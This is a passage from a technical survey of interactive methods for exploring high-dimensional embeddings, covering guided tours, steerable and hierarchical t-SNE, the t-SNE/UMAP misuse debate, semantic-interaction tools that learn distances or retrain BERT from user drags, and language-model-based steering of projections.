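A blend of orthonormal matrices is usually not orthonormal. For example, the average of the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. Without a correction, the cloud would shrink by 29% along that axis in the middle of the move and then expand again, and a viewer might mistake the change for a feature of the data. dtour therefore corrects every frame with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which rescales the first column to length 1, subtracts from the second column any component along the first, and rescales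 the second to length 1. dtour uses the distance d only to set the pace, so that the view turns at a constant speed.

In manual mode, the scatterplot has one handle for each dimension. The handle for dimension i ends at the point given by row i of F, which is where a step of length 1 along that dimension lands on the screen. A long handle means the dimension contributes strongly to the view, and a handle of length zero means the dimension is perpendicular to the screen. When the user drags a handle, dtour takes the new position as the target for that row and makes the columns orthonormal again. The other handles have to move too, because the squared entries in each column add up to 1, so one dimension can gain influence only if others lose it.

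*dtour* demonstrates this on 346,000 immune cells, each measured for nine surface proteins. The user selects the regulatory T cells during the guided tour, switches to manual mode and drags the handle for a protein called ICOS. The selected cells separate into a low-ICOS group and a high-ICOS group, which an earlier study had linked to tumours. Dragging is informative here because every dimension is a named protein. A text embedding with 768 dimensions would need 768 handles, none of which would have a meaning of its own.

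On an Apple M1 Max laptop, dtour draws at least 60 frames per second for up to 5 million points, 40 for 10 million and 25 for 20 million. *dtour* supports the design with worked examples but reports no user study, so it is still unknown whether people find more in a moving view than in a page of static ones.

### Steering t-SNE from a rough start

t-SNE has no matrix to rotate, but it moves its points in small steps, and software can draw every step. Pezzotti, Lelieveldt and colleagues (2015), in *Approximated and User Steerable tSNE for Progressive Visual Analytics*, explain why this alone doesn't make the method interactive. Before the first step, the program has to find every item's nearest neighbours in the full space, and until then there is nothing to draw. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, this took 3,191 seconds.

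The A-tSNE method starts from a quick guess at each point's neighbours and corrects it later. The user sets the *precision*, the average share of guessed neighbours that are correct. At a precision of 0.34, the wait for MNIST fell to 30 seconds and the map was nearly identical to the exact one. At 0.07, where only about six of the 90 neighbours used per image were correct, the wait fell to 13 seconds, and the map looked different but still had distinct clusters.

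The method tolerates so many errors because each link between neighbours acts like a spring that pulls the two items together. If two true neighbours are missing this link, a third item close to both usually still holds them together.

The user can then brush over an interesting region, and A-tSNE finds the exact neighbours of the selected items while the layout keeps moving. It briefly strengthens the pull on each corrected item so that the item can leave a bad position. Correcting only a few items achieves little, since the forces on the items around them are still approximate. The user can therefore let the correction spread outwards from the selection. A movable lens shows which parts of the map are still approximate.

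Pezzotti and colleagues tried A-tSNE on gene activity in the mouse brain, with 61,164 small blocks of tissue as the items and 4,345 genes as the dimensions. The search for neighbours took about 51 seconds instead of 3 hours and 50 minutes. After about 170 seconds several small clusters were visible, each matching one slice of the brain as the laboratory had cut it. Missing values in the data had caused these clusters, not the approximation, since they remained when A-tSNE computed the exact neighbours. When the user switched to a few principal components, the slice clusters disappeared, and within about 200 seconds the map grouped the tissue by anatomical structure. An exact t-SNE map would presumably have contained the same false clusters, but the user would have waited almost four hours to see them.

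With more than about a million items, moving the points becomes slow as well, and A-tSNE loses much of its interactivity.

### Drilling into millions of cells

Immunologists often have that many items, because mass cytometry measures more than 30 proteins on each of millions of cells. To make a t-SNE map, researchers had to discard a large share of the cells at random, which can remove rare types altogether. *Cytosplore* (Höllt, Pezzotti and van Unen, 2016) presented an interactive program for such data. *Visual analysis of mass cytometry data by hierarchical stochastic neighbour embedding* (van Unen, Höllt and colleagues, 2017) then added HSNE, a version of t-SNE with several levels of detail.

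HSNE first links every cell to its nearest neighbours. It starts 100 random walks of 15 steps from each cell, which are more likely to move to similar cells at each step, and keeps the cells that the walks reach most often as *landmarks*. It then starts a second set of walks, each stopping at the first landmark it reaches. A landmark's *area of influence* is the set of cells from which at least one walk ended there. Two landmarks are similar if their areas overlap. Repeating the procedure on the landmarks gives a coarser level, with roughly a tenth as many points each time. Because the walks only follow links between neighbours, the coarse levels don't create shortcuts between groups that are close in a straight line but unconnected.

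The user starts with a map of the coarsest level, selects a group of landmarks, and gets a new map of the points those landmarks represent one level down. Van Unen and colleagues compared the computing times with those of two cell-clustering programs.

| Cells | Cytosplore with HSNE | Other program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 4 minutes | 22 hours (VorteX) |
| 5.2 million | 29 minutes | unfinished after 3 days (VorteX) |
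| 15 million | 3 hours 37 minutes | 40 hours (Phenograph) |

The HSNE times cover the hierarchy and the first map but not the later zooms, so the comparison flatters Cytosplore somewhat.

The more important gain is in finding rare cells. The 5.2 million cells came from gut biopsies and blood samples, and an earlier analysis of the same data had left out 78.8% of them. With all the cells included, van Unen and colleagues zoomed in on a group that made up 1.2% of the total and found 19 clusters in it, three of which the earlier analysis had essentially missed. They leave it to later research to determine whether every such cluster is a distinct cell type with its own function.

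Every zoom opens another map, and a typical exploration has up to five levels with up to five clusters per map. In *CyteGuide*, Höllt, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) observed three regular users, none of whom could keep track of where they had already zoomed in. One skipped whole levels to have fewer maps to manage.

CyteGuide adds a *sunburst* overview, with the coarsest map in the centre and the more detailed maps on rings around it. A strip beside each cluster shows how much each protein varies among the cluster's cells. A new map takes seconds to minutes to compute, but the strip is much faster, so users can see before zooming in that a uniform cluster isn't worth exploring further.

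Five users then tried CyteGuide on 841,644 mouse cells, and four completed the tasks faster with it than without it. One of the four was a co-author, and Höllt and colleagues do not claim that the result is statistically significant. The fifth user normally selected cells by hand and lost time because CyteGuide accepted only automatic clusters.

### Telling structure from artefact

The mouse-brain slices show how data preparation can produce a false cluster. The layout method can also produce one, and *dtour* includes two examples of a user investigating this.

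In the first, the keyframes are finished non-linear maps of the same 70,000 small pictures of clothes, from the Fashion-MNIST collection. dtour aligns the maps and moves each point from its position on one map to its position on the next. Only the keyframes are meaningful, and the frames between them help the viewer keep track of the points. All the maps start from the same neighbour graph but differ in the balance between attraction, which pulls neighbours together, and repulsion, which pushes all points apart. Strong attraction gives a continuous cloud. Raising the repulsion produces a map like UMAP's and then one like t-SNE's, with separate clusters.

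On the UMAP-like map, a tight cluster of 96 points lies among the shirts, dresses and pullovers, far from the main trouser cluster. When the user goes back to a map with weaker repulsion, the 96 points spread out across the layout. *dtour* calls the cluster an artefact of the repulsive forces. Yet all 96 pictures show short trousers, whose compact outline resembles that of a top. The pictures do have something in common, although the repulsion makes their cluster look tight and isolated.

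A cluster that stays together when the repulsion is lowered is probably real, but one that breaks up may be real too, because strong attraction also blurs genuine clusters. A better test is to find each picture's 15 nearest neighbours using the full vectors. If most of the neighbours of each picture in the cluster are also in the cluster, the group exists in the data.

The second example compares a UMAP map with linear views. Biologists commonly reduce gene data with PCA and then run UMAP on the leading components. For 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains, dtour showed the first eight components in successive pairs, beside a UMAP map of the same components. Choroid plexus cells stayed in one cluster throughout the PCA views but formed two distant clusters on the UMAP map. UMAP also separated the blood cells from the rest, while no PCA view showed a comparable gap. Cells from early stages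 of development formed the same progression in both.

A tour of pairs of components can miss a difference that is spread over many components, so *dtour* puts it too strongly when it states that any structure in the UMAP map that is absent from the PCA tour must come from UMAP. Suppose two groups of cells are equally common, each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centroids differ by 1 on each of the eight components. In a view of two components, the centroids are √2 = 1.41 apart, and the best dividing line puts 76% of the cells on the correct side. In the full space, the centroids are √8 = 2.83 apart, and the best division gets 92% right.

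To test the split in the choroid plexus cells, a user could plot them along the line between the centroids of the two UMAP clusters. Two peaks with a gap between them would support the split. Finding the clusters at opposite ends of the line would not by itself support it, because the same would happen if UMAP had cut a single cloud in half.

Switching between t-SNE and UMAP is a weaker check than it seems. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a comparison of the two methods, concludes that they differ mainly in how they arrange points on the map rather than in how they model relationships in the full space. A fault in the data can therefore produce the same false cluster on both maps.

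A cluster can also depend on the embedding model. Another of *dtour*'s examples maps three million titles and abstracts of scientific preprints, embedded with four models. One model, F2LLM, places about 1,200 papers in a compact cluster, while the other three scatter them across their maps. About 84% of these papers are on physics education. F2LLM appears to group them by writing style, while one of the other models spreads them among their fields of physics. Neither arrangement is wrong, but a user looking for papers on the same topic should probably avoid F2LLM, and only a comparison between models would have revealed this.

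### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon and colleagues argue that researchers routinely use the two methods for unsuitable purposes. They divide the uses of a map into seven tasks. t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding outliers, clusters and an item's neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling are better for judging the distance between points or between clusters, the separation of labelled classes, and cluster density.

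Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Most papers that looked for neighbours or clusters had chosen a suitable method, but the share was much lower among those that compared distances or densities. The reviewers found no reason for the choice of method in 44% of the papers.

Their interviews with 12 practitioners suggest several causes. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less common method, and two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. In separate interviews, five of eight specialists in these methods cited software as another cause, saying that t-SNE and UMAP have excellent implementations while practitioners struggle to find a working one for the alternatives.

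Jeon and colleagues showed that unsuitable uses are common, and about half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were unsuitable too. They only compared each method with the task, so their review doesn't show how many of the papers reached a false conclusion. Even a suitable method can produce an unreliable map, such as the blurred PCA map that de Bodt and colleagues made of Wikipedia paragraphs.

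The figures also come from a single field. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers in those fields use PCA and similar linear methods much more often than t-SNE and UMAP. They too interpret the pictures in ways that may lead to bias or spurious findings.

Van Unen and colleagues rely more heavily on these maps. Their program finds clusters from the density of points on the map, without going back to the full vectors. To defend this, they cite a proof that the t-SNE family of methods keeps clusters separate if they are separate in the data, and they recommend checking how much the cells within each cluster vary. The proof implies that clear clusters in the data will appear on the map, but finding clusters this way also requires the converse, and Bergam and colleagues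 showed that clear clusters on the map can come from data with almost no separation.

Van Unen and colleagues also report that 75.5% of the cells in a test fell into matching groups in their analysis and the earlier one. This is weaker support than it appears, because the earlier analysis also used t-SNE.

A moderate position is that the maps are good for suggesting groups but poor for measuring them. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, calls the distances between cell types on a UMAP map meaningless but accepts the map as a first indication of how many types there are. The choroid plexus cells show that even this count can be wrong.

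Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing a method and an accuracy measure that suit the task, then tuning the settings with that measure instead of by eye. They recommend marking the points that the map places badly afterwards. When density matters as well as neighbourhoods, they suggest densMAP, a variant of UMAP that preserves density better.

*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical study of the method, goes further and advises researchers to confirm by experiment anything they find with UMAP. *Immunoprofiling of early, untreated rheumatoid arthritis using mass cytometry* (2021) gives an example of such a check. The researchers used Cytosplore to explore 6.4 million cells from 15 samples and picked out clusters of interest. They then chose the proteins that distinguished these clusters and used a different technique, flow cytometry, to measure them in a second set of samples.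 Flow cytometry identifies cells by their proteins, not their position on a map, so an artefact of the layout would be unlikely to pass this test.

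## Dragging points so that the system learns a new distance

A tour, or a t-SNE map that a user steers, shows distances that the embedding already contains. A user may disagree with those distances, for example because the map separates two items that clearly belong together. In *semantic interaction*, the user corrects the map by dragging items together or apart, and the program treats each move as evidence of how similar the items are. The program searches for a distance function that would have produced the user's layout, then uses it to lay out every item again, including those the user never touched.

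The idea was a response to tools that made users adjust a projection's parameters with sliders. In *Observation-level Interaction with Statistical Models for Visual Analytics*, Endert, Han and colleagues (2011) argued that analysts reason about the data, not the parameters. They showed how a program can infer the parameters of PCA, multidimensional scaling and a third method from the points a user has moved. Leman, House and colleagues (2013) described the result as a pipeline that runs from data to picture and from picture back to model.

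### Learning a weight for each feature

Brown, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Dis-Function*, built a program for tables in which every item has M numerical features. It measures the distance between items x and y as

D(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²,

where θₖ is the weight of feature k. All weights start at 1/M, and the program changes them to fit the user's moves.

Suppose three points are at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 4) and C = (4, 0). With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the squared distance from A is 8.5 to B and 8 to C, so C is slightly closer. If the user thinks A and B are alike and drags them together, the program can bring them closer by moving weight from the second feature, where they differ most, to the first. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the squared distances are 2.5 to B and 14.4 to C.

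The new weights also apply to items the user ignored, such as E = (4, 5).

| Pair | Squared distance, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Squared distance, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| A and C | 8 | 14.4 |
| B and E | 5 | 8.2 |
| C and E | 12.5 | 2.5 |

E was closer to B than to C, and now it is closer to C. In this way, a few moves can reorganise a large collection, but they can also have effects the user never intended.

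To tell Dis-Function what to change, the user marks two sets of points and moves them relative to each other. For each pair with one point in each set, the program computes U, the distance on the screen after the move divided by the distance before. For all other pairs, U is 1. It then looks for the weights that minimise

Σ L (D_new − U × D_old)²,

summed over all pairs of items. Pairs that the user didn't move thus pull the weights back towards the old distances, which also preserves some of the effect of earlier moves. The factor L prevents them from drowning out the new move. It is 1 for an unmoved pair and N(N − 1) / (|Y₁| |Y₂|) − 1 for a moved one, where N is the number of items and |Y₁| and |Y₂| are the sizes of the two sets. With 178 items and two sets of five, each of the 25 moved pairs counts 1,259 times as much as an unmoved pair. Together, they have about twice the influence of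 the other 15,728 pairs.

Brown and colleagues tested the program with ten people and a well-known table of 178 wines, which has 13 features and three classes. They added ten columns of random numbers to see whether the users' moves would lower the weights of these columns, and all ten users ended up with low weights on them. The users were satisfied with the map after 4 to 12 rounds, 7.3 on average. Brown and colleagues also predicted each wine's class from its nearest neighbour among the other wines, and were correct for 89% of the wines with equal weights and for 92% to 97% with the users' weights.

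The participants were not wine experts, so the program coloured each point by its true class, and they moved points of the same colour together. The test therefore shows that dragging can convey a grouping the user already sees, but not how well an expert would do with uncoloured points and only a vague sense of which wines are alike. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, since they come from the same wines and classes that guided the dragging.

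The participants soon noticed that moving only a few points hardly changed the distance function. Moving points together worked better than pushing them apart. Two points can approach each other in only one way but can separate in any direction. After a push, the program also sometimes reoriented the whole map, so that users could hardly relate it to the previous one. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing a push with two pulls. To separate sets A and B, the user moves A towards points far from B, and then B towards points far from A.

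A bar chart of the weights shows which features now matter. For a table of wines, this may be the most useful result, because the user can see, for example, that alcohol content matters and colour doesn't. The user can also export the weights to another program, for instance to cluster the wines.

### Which points a move refers to

Virginia Tech's *Andromeda*, which users can try in online notebooks, learns weights in a similar way but uses only the points that the user has moved or highlighted. It draws its map by multidimensional scaling of the weighted distances. After a move it solves the reverse problem: the positions are fixed, and it looks for the weights that minimise

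Σ (distance on the map − √(Σₖ ωₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²))².

The outer sum covers only pairs of selected points, and ωₖ is the weight of feature k. Andromeda then lays out all the items again with the new weights.

Wang, Wenskovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging cognitive gaps between user and model in interactive dimension reduction*, describe how people get confused about which points the program learns from. In their example, a user exploring a table of animals drags the zebra away from the giraffe and towards the rabbit, meaning to compare all three. But the user has selected only the zebra, and the program has no distances to learn from unless the user also highlights the giraffe and the rabbit.

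Wang and colleagues added visual cues to make this clear. Selected points turn orange, the rest fade to grey, and lines between the selected points show whether each relative distance has grown or shrunk. They tested the cues with 69 students who had learned about dimension reduction, 33 using the original version and 36 the new one. The students had to group certain animals from a table of 49 animals and 85 attributes. When asked to make three clusters of two animals each, 54.5% of students selected the right points with the original version, compared with 80.5% with the new one. The average score over all three questions was 0.58 with the original version and 0.79 with the new one (p = 0.003). The cues help, but about a fifth of the students who had them still selected the wrong points for a simple instruction, and people with a vaguer goal may well do worse.

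Making a cluster caused another problem. Suppose a user drags a German shepherd, an otter and a dolphin together, halving all three distances. Andromeda can produce these distances by dividing every weight by four, which halves every other distance too. The whole map shrinks, and the three animals are no closer to each other relative to the rest. For the same reason, the original version required at least three selected points, with some moving closer together and some further apart.

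The new version checks whether the distances between the selected points have all shrunk or all grown. If so, it picks three untouched animals at random and adds the distances between them to the sum, so shrinking everything no longer gives a good fit. Wang and colleagues tried between 2 and 30 such animals and found that larger samples generally made the new clusters looser. Because the animals are chosen at random, the same move can lead to different weights. A user who gets a surprising map could repeat the move before interpreting it.

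People also tried to interpret the map's horizontal and vertical axes as features, but the axes are no more meaningful here than on a UMAP map.

### Dropping points at the ends of an axis

*InterAxis* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2015) gives the directions a meaning by letting users define them with examples. Each axis of a scatterplot has a drop zone at both ends, and the user drags items that represent two opposites into the zones. The program subtracts the centroid of the low end from that of the high end, as the Embedding Projector does for its custom axes. It then rescales the result to length 1 to get a vector T, and places every item x at T · x. If B is at the high end and C at the low end, then B − C = (−3, 4) and T = (−0.6, 0.8). This puts A at 0, B at 2.6, C at −2.4 and E at 1.6. This example omits InterAxis's first step, which converts each feature to a range from 0 to 1. The program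 doesn't have to search for a solution, so the plot changes almost at once.

In one scenario, an imagined buyer explores 387 cars with 18 attributes. She drops a Subaru WRX STi, which she likes, at the top of the vertical axis and her own Pontiac Vibe, which she doesn't, at the bottom. A bar chart shows that the new axis combines all-wheel drive, sports car, horsepower and not being a wagon. She then builds a horizontal axis from three SUVs and a sedan, notices that it includes fuel economy, and drags that bar to give fuel economy more weight. A BMW 330xi appears in the corner of the plot that matches what she wants.

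The chart shows her every attribute that distinguishes the two cars, including those unrelated to why she likes one of them. The risk of being misled is greater in another scenario, in which a tourist drops three high-crime cities at one end of an axis and three low-crime cities at the other. Of the table's 112 attributes, the share of Black residents and the share of vacant houses are among the strongest on her axis. She concludes that vacant houses help describe dangerous cities. With only six cities, however, many attributes will differ between the two ends by chance or because they vary along with something else, so she can't tell from the axis what makes a city dangerous.

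A straight axis also can't represent a preference that changes along the axis. *AxiSketcher*, which presents a later tool for drawing curved axes, gives the example of a buyer who cares about design in expensive cars and fuel economy in cheap ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and another that affects text. When each column counts a word, two example documents have nonzero values in only a small fraction of the columns, so documents that use none of their words all land near the origin. Learned embeddings largely avoid this problem because nearly all of their coordinates are nonzero.

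### Retraining the encoder

Feature weights are informative when the features have meaningful names, such as horsepower. A neural embedding's coordinates have no such names, so a user can't interpret a high weight on coordinate 412.

The weights also limit what the program can learn. Suppose that topic varies along the direction (1, 1) of a two-dimensional embedding and writing style along (1, −1). With weights θ₁ and θ₂, a step along either direction has a squared length of θ₁ + θ₂, so no choice of weights can make topic count for more than style. If the embedding were rotated by 45 degrees, each attribute would have its own coordinate and could be weighted separately, but training does not guarantee this alignment.

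A more general distance, (x − y)ᵀA(x − y) with a full matrix A, can stretch the space in any direction. But for a 768-dimensional embedding, A has 295,296 independent entries, far more than a user's moves can determine.

Bian and North (2021), in *DeepSI*, change the embedding itself. They use BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. In their baseline, BERT stays fixed and the program learns 768 weights, much as Andromeda does. In the new version, the program drops the weights and adjusts BERT's 110 million internal parameters until the distances between its vectors match the distances between the moved documents. It minimises

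Σ (‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ − ‖BERT(dᵢ) − BERT(dⱼ)‖)²,

where dᵢ is a moved document and yᵢ its new position on the map. The retrained model then embeds every document again, and multidimensional scaling draws the new map. The space can now bend as well as stretch, so documents that no set of weights would bring together may become neighbours.

In one demonstration, an analyst worked with COVID-19 research articles about four risk factors. After the analyst dragged 12 articles into four clusters, the retrained model grouped the rest by risk factor much more clearly than before. Bian and North also simulated users on three text collections with known labels. Retraining captured the intended groups more accurately than reweighting the features of a fixed BERT model, and it needed fewer moves.

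This may seem odd, since you would expect 110 million parameters to need more examples than 768 weights. Bian and North's explanation is that retraining adds no new parameters that the program must learn from scratch. BERT already encodes a great deal about language, so a few examples are enough to adjust it. However, the user no longer gets a list of weights to inspect and can judge the change only by its effect on the documents.

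ImageSI (2024) applies the same approach to image models. Zhu, Chen and Faust (2026) point out in *KeySI* that ImageSI has an advantage over DeepSI, because its map can show the images themselves and users see at a glance which ones to move. In DeepSI, documents appear as dots, so users have to open and read documents before moving any.

### Grouping keywords instead of documents

KeySI removes most of this reading by letting users sort keywords. The program extracts nouns from the collection, merges forms such as "smoke" and "smoker", and shows the most representative ones on a map. Users collect a few keywords for each concept and can put words for unwanted subjects into an *Exclude* group. In one example, "nicotine", "smoking" and "smoker" define the first concept, "cancer", "tumour" and "chemotherapy" define the second, and words such as "kidney" and "seizures" go into *Exclude*.

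KeySI then retrieves every document that contains one of a group's keywords. Some of these will be wrong. "Baseball", for instance, also retrieves a crime report about vandalism with a baseball bat. To filter them out, the program computes a *prototype* for each group by averaging the embeddings of the documents found for each keyword, then averaging these averages and rescaling the result to length 1. Each keyword thus has the same influence, however common it is. A document's *gap score* is

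G = cosine similarity to the closest prototype − cosine similarity to the second closest.

Suppose a match report has a similarity of 0.70 to the sports prototype and 0.40 to the computing prototype, while a crime report has 0.42 and 0.40. Their gap scores are 0.30 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.10, KeySI keeps the match report as an example of sports and drops the crime report. In practice, the program sets a separate threshold for each group. It also keeps a document only if the closest prototype belongs to a group whose keywords retrieved that document.

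The remaining documents serve as training examples for BERT. Training first uses a *triplet loss*,

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where a and p are documents from the same group, n comes from another group, and m is a margin. If d(a, p) is 0.6, d(a, n) is 0.8 and m is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once n is at least 0.5 further from a than p is, so training effort goes to documents near the boundary between groups. A *centre-pull loss* then makes each group more compact by reducing the average distance between its documents and its prototype. KeySI goes through filtering and training twice, with a strict threshold first and a looser one afterwards, when the partly retrained model can place ambiguous documents better.

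To test the filter, Zhu and colleagues added an off-topic keyword to each group. Across five pairs of concepts, the filter raised the share of retrieved documents that were correct from 43–75% to 61–93%, but it also discarded 6–17% of the correct documents.

They then checked documents, most of which they had not used in training. In a collection of 7,600 news items, they looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each item about sport or about science and technology. The average share of neighbours with the same label rose from 68% to 76%. For cancer and smoking in the 62 COVID-19 articles, it rose from 39% to 100%. Because that collection is so small, the news result is probably a better guide to what a user can expect.

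Eight people, four of them doctoral students in computer science, compared KeySI with DeepSI. They had ten minutes with each tool to convey two concepts, such as sports and computers, in a collection of newsgroup posts.

| Measure | KeySI | DeepSI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 3.35 minutes | 7.30 minutes |
| Finished within ten minutes | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Mean workload score (lower is better) | 1.75 | 3.63 |
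| Preferred overall | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Better for understanding the topics | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The true time difference is probably larger, because the two unfinished attempts count as ten minutes. Several participants said that reading full documents gave them a fuller understanding of the topics. This may explain the last row, though a five-to-three split could easily be chance.

A study of eight people can detect a difference that is large and nearly universal. If people had no preference between the tools, all eight would choose KeySI in only one of every 256 such studies, on average. But a study this small can't estimate the size of the advantage precisely, and it could easily miss less common difficulties. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 43% chance of affecting none of the eight.

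The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of keywords. DeepSI's users had no search function in Zhu and colleagues' study, so they had to find suitable documents by opening them one at a time. DeepSI with a search box might have been almost as fast. The study didn't compare the quality of the resulting embeddings either, so it doesn't show that the faster method teaches the model better.

Topics like sport and computers also suit KeySI, since nouns identify them well. Concepts like "disappointed" or "politely written" would be much harder to express, because KeySI keeps only nouns. A user who drags documents can group them by qualities like these, or even by one they can't name.

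Even suitable nouns can retrieve the wrong documents. In a second task, with product reviews, "bag" was meant to capture fashion accessories but also retrieved reviews of dog bags. Participants found the error by inspecting the documents, moved these reviews to Exclude and retrained the model.

### Where the mechanism breaks down

Many distance functions usually fit a few moves. In the example with four items, suppose the user's only requirement is that B be closer to A than C is. Any weight above 0.52 on the first feature, with the rest on the second, achieves this. If the first weight is below about 0.73, E remains closer to B than to C, and above that it is closer to C. Both maps meet the user's requirement, so the fitting procedure determines which one appears.

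With larger embeddings, the user's moves determine much less of the new distance. Moving twelve documents gives 66 pairwise distances, too few to determine 768 weights, let alone BERT's parameters. The user would have to place 40 documents just to have as many distances as weights. Dis-Function favors distances close to the old ones, and DeepSI starts from a trained model. Both choices make the result more sensible, but neither adds information about what the user wanted.

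If the documents a user moved together end up in a tight cluster, that is no evidence that they belong together, though it is easy to mistake for confirmation. A model with millions of adjustable parameters can probably bring almost any dozen documents together, even a random dozen. A better test is to leave some documents that should belong to the group unmoved and see whether they end up near it. If they don't, the model has only learned where to put the documents the user moved.

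Moving points also leaves the user's reason implicit. *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (Liu, Krokos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of product reviews that an analyst might sort by type of product or by whether the reviewer was satisfied. If the analyst drags three favourable reviews of clothes together, the grouping fits both criteria. The analyst can narrow this down by adding an unfavourable review of clothes or a favourable review of a computer to the group, but first has to notice the ambiguity.

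Finally, each correction takes time. Dis-Function needed about a second for 178 wines, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of items, so ten times as many would take about a hundred times as long. A full KeySI cycle, including the choice of keywords, took 60 seconds for 62 documents and 210 seconds for 7,600, on a computer with a powerful graphics card. Such waits discourage people from trying a different grouping to see how much the map depends on the first. In *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections*, Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026) leave the embedding model unchanged and have a language model describe the user's groups in words, partly because retraining after every interaction takes a lot of computation.

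## Grouping examples and describing the groups in words

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 change how a map arranges items without retraining the encoder. A language model describes the distinction that interests the user, and the encoder turns that description into vectors. The program then mixes these vectors with the items' own vectors before drawing the map.

### Naming the categories in a prompt

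In the method of Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2025), in *Creating User-steerable Projections with Interactive Semantic Mapping*, the user types a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a photograph shows day or night. Qwen, a model that accepts both images and text, answers the question for every item. A second model, CLIP, embeds images and texts in the same 512-dimensional space, so the program can mix a photograph's vector x with the vector y of an answer such as "It is Night":

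x′ = (1 − a)x + ay.

The weight a sets how much the answer counts. The default, 0.5, averages the two vectors. (Oliveira and colleagues write α for the weight of the data, so their α is 1 − a.) Any projection method can then draw a map of the mixed vectors.

To measure how well a map separates groups, they use the *silhouette score*. If u is an item's average distance to the other members of its group, and v its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, then the item's score is

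s = (v − u) / max(u, v).

The average score over all items is close to 1 for clearly separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. On a UMAP map of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, asking Qwen for the class raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.73.

Other questions were about information that the class labels don't contain. When Qwen sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into day and night, t-SNE placed the night pictures in small clusters of boats, cars and animals. Most of these clusters lay near daytime pictures of similar things. Qwen also classified a picture of a ship at what looks like dusk as night, probably wrongly.

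For Fashion-MNIST, the question was whether an item of clothing looked modern or old-fashioned. The map separated the two groups well, but there are no correct answers to check it against, so it mainly shows how Qwen judges clothes. The silhouette score on the UMAP map fell from 0.28 to 0.05. The score apparently measures the separation of the ten types of clothing, and the new division cuts across them. De Bodt and colleagues warn that separating chosen classes in a projection may lose the data's own structure if those classes aren't the data's most prominent feature.

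Oliveira and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their maps reflect the original data about as well as ordinary ones do. On the same map of clothes, *trustworthiness*, the extent to which neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data, rose from 0.972 to 0.982. It would be odd for a map of altered vectors to preserve the original neighbours better than a map of the original vectors. The researchers say the added answers make the data easier to project, which suggests that they compared each steered map with the mixed vectors. If so, the scores don't show that the map is faithful to the original embedding.

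Qwen labels 2.4 to 3.6 images per second, so 5,000 images take between 23 and 35 minutes. After that, the user can change a without waiting. A greater limitation is that the user has to name the categories in advance, which is hard for someone who sees that a few documents belong together but can't yet say why.

### Describing a few examples

In *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, by Liu and colleagues, the user instead starts from the documents, selecting a few on the map and putting them into groups. A language model then writes a *cluster card* for each group, with a name, a short description, and criteria for what belongs in the group and what doesn't. For the ambiguous group of three favourable reviews of clothes, the card shows whether the model defined the group by clothes or by customer satisfaction.

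The model also writes a short text about each grouped document, explaining how it fits its group and differs from the other groups. It then compares each remaining document with the cards and writes a similar text if the document clearly matches one group. Documents with weak or ambiguous matches are left unchanged.

The program can attach the new text to the document before embedding it, or embed the text separately and blend the two vectors:

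E′ = (1 − a)E_base + aE_aug,

where E_base is the embedding of the document and E_aug that of the new text. This is the same formula as before, except that each document now has its own text instead of one of a few standard answers.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the method on 120 Amazon reviews of computer products, drugstore goods, sports equipment and clothes, half positive and half negative. With a = 0.75, the method produced one map of the reviews organised by product and another organised by sentiment. A complaint about a tight, uncomfortable garment appeared among the clothing reviews on the first map and among the negative reviews on the second.

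Liu and colleagues then ran a test on 112 papers from a visualisation conference, in four groups based on the conference sessions. To simulate a user, the program drew five papers at random from each group. They doubled the silhouette score so that 1 represents groups that are well separated but not extremely compact. They also measured what share of each paper's ten nearest neighbours on the map belonged to the same group. Without steering, the doubled silhouette score was 0.21 and the share of neighbours was 0.55.

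| Weight of the new text (a) | Gain in doubled silhouette | Gain in share of neighbours from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The silhouette gain was largest at a = 1, where the map is based only on what the language model wrote about the papers, not on the papers' own embeddings. A high score can therefore mean that the map has replaced the original embedding, so the score alone is a poor guide to choosing a. Liu and colleagues suggest values between 0.5 and 0.75 to preserve some of the original arrangement.

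As a control, they replaced the model's texts with random passages of the same length from the same paper. The silhouette score then fell by 0.09 to 0.23, depending on how they added the passages, so the gains didn't come from adding just any text.

The test provides less evidence about whether the model would skip documents that belong to none of the user's groups. With five examples per group, the model wrote texts for about 96% of the papers that the simulated user hadn't grouped, which was reasonable because every paper belonged to one of the four groups. In a real collection, many documents may belong to none.

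### Prototypes instead of a call for every document

Calling a language model for every document becomes expensive as a collection grows. *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections* (Liu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a cheaper method, which calls the model once to describe all the groups and does the rest with vector arithmetic.

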